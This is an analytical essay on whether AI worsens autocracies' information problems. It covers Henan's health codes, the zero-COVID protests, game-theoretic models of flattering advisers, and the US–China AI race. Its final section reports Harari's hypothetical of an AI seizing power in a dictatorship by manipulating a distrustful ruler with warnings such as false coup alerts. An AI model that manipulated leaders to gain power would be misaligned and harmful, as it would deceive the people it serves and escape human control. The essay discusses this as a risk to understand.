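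In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province, who could not withdraw their savings, set out to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported that some arrived with green COVID health codes that turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. An official investigation found that 1,317 people had received red codes and that the officials responsible worked on "social control" in the city's pandemic task force, according to Zhang in the *South China Morning Post*. Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* reported that these officials had ordered the change without authorization and asked a data company to make it. The authorities punished five of them, according to The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health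 codes of bank depositors* (2022).

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat Henan as a failure of automated control. It was an embarrassment, because it showed the whole country that officials could use a health measure against people who wanted their money back. But officials wanted to stop those particular depositors and stopped many of them, so the red codes were not false positives in the political sense. The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that others still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat them. People decided whom to block without a program predicting who would protest, and the software let them do it quickly. The case also qualifies Roberts's point about human agents, because the technology gave local officials a new power to abuse.

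The larger protests came in November. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words the police could object to, and some people made openly political demands. Thornton describes workers impoverished by lockdowns, along with weary students and middle-class residents, supported online by Chinese people overseas. Few would have looked like organizers beforehand, and a system that watches known dissidents reveals little about such a crowd. The authorities then looked for "foreign forces" behind the protests. Thornton takes this as a sign that they could not recognize unorganized anger. This is good evidence for Farrell's side, though the mistake seems to have come from ideology rather than an algorithm.

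On December 7 the government abandoned most of the controls, but the protests may not have been the main cause. The official account from the state news agency Xinhua, as described by The Spectator, is that the leadership had already decided on November 10, before the mass protests, to start easing. Xinhua has an obvious reason to prefer that version. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, independently attributes the change mainly to the economic cost, a more infectious variant that the controls could not stop, and the end of the Party Congress, after which the leadership had less political reason to keep the policy. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, gives the protests more credit in South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, calling them a major factor in speeding up the change. The two accounts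 are compatible if the government was already moving toward easing and the protests sped it up.

The police detained some of the protesters even as the rules loosened, and the party stayed in power. Lind cites this as another occasion when observers wrongly expected public anger to endanger the regime. Pan argues that the lockdowns provoked a backlash because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population, while political surveillance mostly burdens a few. This suggests that a government could avoid protests like those of November 2022 by keeping its repression narrow.

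None of this depended much on machine learning. Officials ordered the lockdowns, and people were angry about being shut in, not about algorithmic errors. Zero-COVID shows that a government with extensive digital surveillance can provoke unrest, fail to prevent it and still survive, but the same would probably have happened if the government had used paper passes.

Iran is a more violent example. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

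## Weakness, danger and the AI race

A government that overestimates its own strength can start a war it will probably lose. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. A war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, and the attacker has a 30% chance of winning. On average, fighting is worth 30 minus 20, or 10, to the attacker and 70 minus 20, or 50, to the defender. Both would do better with a deal that gave the attacker between 10 and 50. But if the attacker's generals tell their ruler the chance of winning is 90%, the ruler expects 70 from fighting. The defender won't offer more than 50, so the false report leads to war, making the regime both weaker and more dangerous.

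Bad information leads to war mainly when it makes rulers overconfident, or afraid that somebody else is about to attack. If the generals had said 10%, the ruler would have expected to lose by fighting and would have accepted almost any deal. Flattery makes rulers overconfident, so flattering reports are more dangerous than reports that are merely unreliable.

Farrell and colleagues warned that AI could amplify nationalist prejudice and so strengthen factions that want to conquer territory. They didn't spell out the steps, but this could happen if censors delete posts that doubt the army, a program trained on the remaining posts overestimates public support for war, and a minister who favors an invasion uses that estimate to argue for it.

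Machine learning caused neither of the essay's historical disasters, the famine of 1959–61 and the invasion of Ukraine. The famine came long before governments had such software, and the essay does not claim that an algorithm misled Putin. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes an entirely human failure, in which Putin came to rely on old personal connections, gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not support the invasion. These cases show how much harm a misinformed autocrat can do, but not whether AI would add to it.

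### Why a dictator might prefer bad advisers

Egorov and Sonin built a mathematical model of what they call "degenerate autocracy" to explain why a rational dictator would end up with such poor advice. In each period the ruler is vulnerable to the opposition with probability q, but doesn't know which periods these are. A safe policy always keeps the ruler in power but lowers the ruler's payoff. A risky policy has no such penalty, but the ruler loses power if the period is a vulnerable one. The ruler therefore hires an adviser, whose judgment of the danger is correct with probability θ. The ruler can choose any θ from one half, which is no better than a coin toss, up to one.

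An adviser who sees that the ruler is vulnerable can say that all is well, let the ruler fall, and collect a reward R from the opposition. If the adviser was wrong and the ruler survives, the adviser suffers a punishment π instead of earning the wage w. An adviser who has seen signs of danger will lie if

R > w + (1 − q)(1 − θ)(w + π) / (qθ)

Mediocre advisers are more loyal because they are less sure who will win. For example, suppose the ruler is vulnerable half the time, the wage is one year's salary, and the punishment is as bad as losing 17 years' salary. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will betray the ruler for anything over 3 years' salary. One who is right 60% of the time will want more than 13, because there is a 40% chance that the ruler is safe and will punish the lie.

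Rulers who expect to be executed if they fall need more loyalty than those who expect a quiet retirement, so they can't take the same risk of having a clever adviser. In the model, executing a defeated rival makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing rivals, which makes a future winner less willing to spare the ruler's life. A ruler who has already killed one rival has no reputation left to protect and will kill the next one too. Because losing power is now more likely to mean death, the ruler hires less competent advisers and becomes more likely to make a fatal mistake. This is the main result, and it doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

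Egorov and Sonin say that their model is not a theory of war. The adviser in the model reports on the ruler's safety at home, whereas Putin misjudged another country. Applying the model to Ukraine therefore requires assuming that advisers chosen for loyalty are bad at judging both domestic threats and foreign countries, which is reasonable. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, also argues that no single model can explain the invasion and that it would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition.

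An autocracy can slow this decline by changing its leaders. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov argued that China had kept "resetting the clock" because earlier presidents left after about a decade. China removed presidential term limits under Xi Jinping, and Egorov saw no reason to think Xi's second decade would avoid the decline.

### Lies that advisers can't take back

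The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, treats the ruler more like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. The ruler sets a target, such as a harvest of 100 million tons, and orders corrections whenever results seem to miss it. The variable v is the true gap between the result and the target, and e is the distortion in the advisers' reports. If the harvest is 90, v is −10. If the advisers report 98, e is −8, so the ruler sees a gap of only 2 and corrects for 2 instead of 10. Two equations describe how the gap and the distortion change over time:

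dv = α(−v + e) dt + σ dW

de = −k g(e, v) dt

Here α is the speed at which orders take effect, σ dW stands for random events such as bad weather, and k sets how fast the lies grow. The function g is never negative, so the lies never shrink. Putkaradze reasons that an adviser who reported 98 million tons last year can't admit to 90 million this year without explaining what happened to the other 8 million. The lies grow faster when results are bad, though the growth slows once the lies are very large.

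In the simulations, results improve for about the first year and then get steadily worse. The true gap between results and the target grows, but the lies grow with it, so the reported gap stays small and the ruler still believes the country is nearly on target. A harsher ruler whose orders take effect ten times faster cuts the growing errors by only about half.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. When Putkaradze let advisers quietly withdraw small lies while results were close to the target, some simulated regimes stayed stable for 40 years, although several shocks in quick succession could still ruin them. Putkaradze also fitted the model to the gap between official figures and Western estimates of Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The curve fits fairly well, but this is a weak test because Putkaradze chose some of the parameters to make it fit.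 The value of k was based on the eight to ten years that democratic leaders typically serve, not on evidence about how fast officials' lies grow.

### What AI would have to change

In both models, rulers end up misinformed even without AI. In Egorov and Sonin's model, AI would make matters worse if it made repression more effective, because rulers would then have more reason to start killing their rivals. But they would face fewer challengers, so they might not fall any sooner. AI would also do harm if the ruler trusted a program that was less accurate than it seemed.

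But AI could also remove the ruler's dilemma. A program has no pay or office to gain by joining the opposition, so if it were accurate, the ruler would have competent advice without the risk of defection. The engineers who build and adjust the program would still have careers to protect, though, so the ruler might face the same problem with them.

In Putkaradze's model, AI would do harm by making lies grow faster, for instance if officials used chatbots to write thousands of convincing false reports. AI would help if it measured results directly, as China's automated air monitors did for a while. Neither model therefore predicts the essay's AI-driven spiral, which also depends on AI learning the officials' lies instead of bypassing them.

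### The essay's advice to democracies

Farrell and colleagues argued that democracies shouldn't welcome autocracies' blunders, because people inside those countries would suffer first. They thought that China's treatment of the Uyghurs, for example, could become much worse. They also opposed making the blunders worse by corrupting official records or planting misinformation on an autocracy's social media. They argued that the two kinds of society are connected, so the false data could spread back into democracies, and that a misled government's decisions could have unpredictable effects abroad. They rejected a race for AI dominance too, because it would extend the rivalry between the United States and China further. They wrote that both racing and sabotage risked catastrophe and possibly war.

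The argument against sabotage is good, because a saboteur has little control over the direction of the ruler's errors. In the province example, false data could easily make a 30% chance look like 90%.

Farrell and colleagues recommended shared international rules instead. They noted that Chinese agencies disagreed about how to regulate AI, and that some seemed to recognize its dangers to the government itself. Broad international principles might spread knowledge of those dangers.

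This is the weakest part of the essay. It names no rule that would break a feedback loop, and autocrats usually avoid the obvious candidates, such as independent audits and uncensored surveys. It also overlooks a trade-off. A better-informed government might start fewer wars, but Yang's experiment suggests that better data would also help it censor people.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that machines won't refuse a dictator's orders, though soldiers and police sometimes do. A government might use swarms of armed drones to follow every citizen, or combine surveillance with propaganda tailored to each person. Amodei also thinks AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown it in words or actions.

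If AI could do that, the dictator's information problem would largely disappear. But Amodei is describing future systems and gives no evidence that software can detect opinions people have successfully hidden. The drones are a more serious objection to the essay, because a dictator could use them without knowing what anyone thinks.

Amodei concludes that democracies must stay ahead of China and should not sell it chips, chip-making tools or data centers. China is several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and Amodei expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. Withholding the chips would let democracies develop AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Amodei considers this urgent because each generation of AI can help build the next, which may make the leader very hard to catch.

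Amodei also told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were about level, it would make sense for both to keep advancing the technology. So he wants a lead partly in order to slow down, whereas Farrell and colleagues feared that seeking dominance would intensify the race. He accepts that democracies could abuse the same tools, and would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

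Amodei and the essay could both be right, and that would be worse than if only one were. An autocracy could then be misinformed and dangerous without being weak. When officers refuse an order, the ruler learns that something may be wrong with the plan. If drones carried out every order and software confirmed the ruler's beliefs, the ruler would lose that warning and might also survive mistakes that would otherwise end the regime.

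### Critics of the race

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues, in reply to Amodei, that a government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad, and that the United States has a far worse record of attacking other countries than China does. It also warns of a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defenses for preparations to attack. It notes that an arms race would profit Amodei's company.

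Autocracy and aggression are different but may be related. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that dictatorships started nearly all wars since 1945, with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a prominent exception. Dictatorships could be more warlike on average even if China has been less warlike than the United States.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in China, doubts that the race has a finish line. Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that software is much harder to guard than nuclear material. Graylin also argues that a short lead may have little military value, because the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and a competitor may have caught up by then.

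In spring 2026 Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and noted that it had narrowed while Washington was tightening chip controls. Graylin gives no source for these figures. Even if they are right, they don't prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up faster without them. Graylin also cites OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where four of the six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026. But Chinese models cost about a tenth as much, so their popularity may reflect price more than ability.

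In December 2026 the strongest public models still came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind. The leading companies also had stronger models that they had not released, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap precisely. The gap is still much shorter than the several-year lag in chipmaking that Amodei's plan relies on.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. If progress is steady, China will get each new ability a few months after the United States. Amodei fears that if each generation makes the next arrive sooner, the same few months could mean a very large difference in ability.

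### Good engineering under bad government

"Spirals of Delusion" can't settle this dispute, because a state can misread its own people and still build excellent technology. Engineers can test a coding model by running its code and a missile by seeing where it lands, and neither test depends on what frightened citizens are willing to say. The Soviet government published false grain figures in the 1930s and tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and China has more recently combined repression with innovation. A person could accept the essay's whole argument about feedback and still reasonably fear Chinese cyberattacks or weapons.

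Technical strength is equally poor evidence of good government. Graylin cites an Australian institute's finding that China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies, but that lead doesn't show whether a county official dares to report a riot.

One of the essay's reasons for playing down the race is weaker now than it was in 2022. Farrell and colleagues argued then that success in one area of AI doesn't easily carry over to another, so a company that excels at choosing videos for teenagers gains little advantage in battlefield weapons. That was a fair description of most commercial AI at the time, but by late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, look for security flaws and answer questions about biology. According to Amodei, the evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. By December 2026 the leading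 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Armed forces have begun to use such models too. Graylin mentions reports that the American military used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model then 20 months old, to plan operations against Iran. A lead in AI is therefore probably worth more than the essay allowed, although the model's age supports Graylin's point about slow approval. The essay's argument about feedback doesn't depend on how much a lead is worth.

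### Harari's later view

Harari, whose 2018 article the essay set out to rebut, has since come to see more dangers for dictators. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argued that dictators rule through fear and can't frighten an algorithm. A chatbot trained on the Russian constitution might repeat its promise of free speech at awkward moments, and no threat of prison would stop it. But engineers can retrain or filter a chatbot, and the frequent refusals that Pan and Xu found in Chinese models suggest that these methods work fairly well.

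Harari also argued that an AI could seize power more easily in a dictatorship. In a democracy it would have to get past courts, legislators and journalists, but in a dictatorship it might only need to manipulate one distrustful person. If a security program warns a dictator that the defense minister is planning a coup, ignoring the warning could be fatal. But a dictator who always obeys such warnings lets the program decide who stays in the government.

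Democracies may also be at risk. Amodei notes that AI tools need so few operators that a small group could get around the usual safeguards. Harari's scenario is hypothetical, but Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that a dictator might be fooled by the program's warning because he was afraid to hire advisers competent enough to check it.
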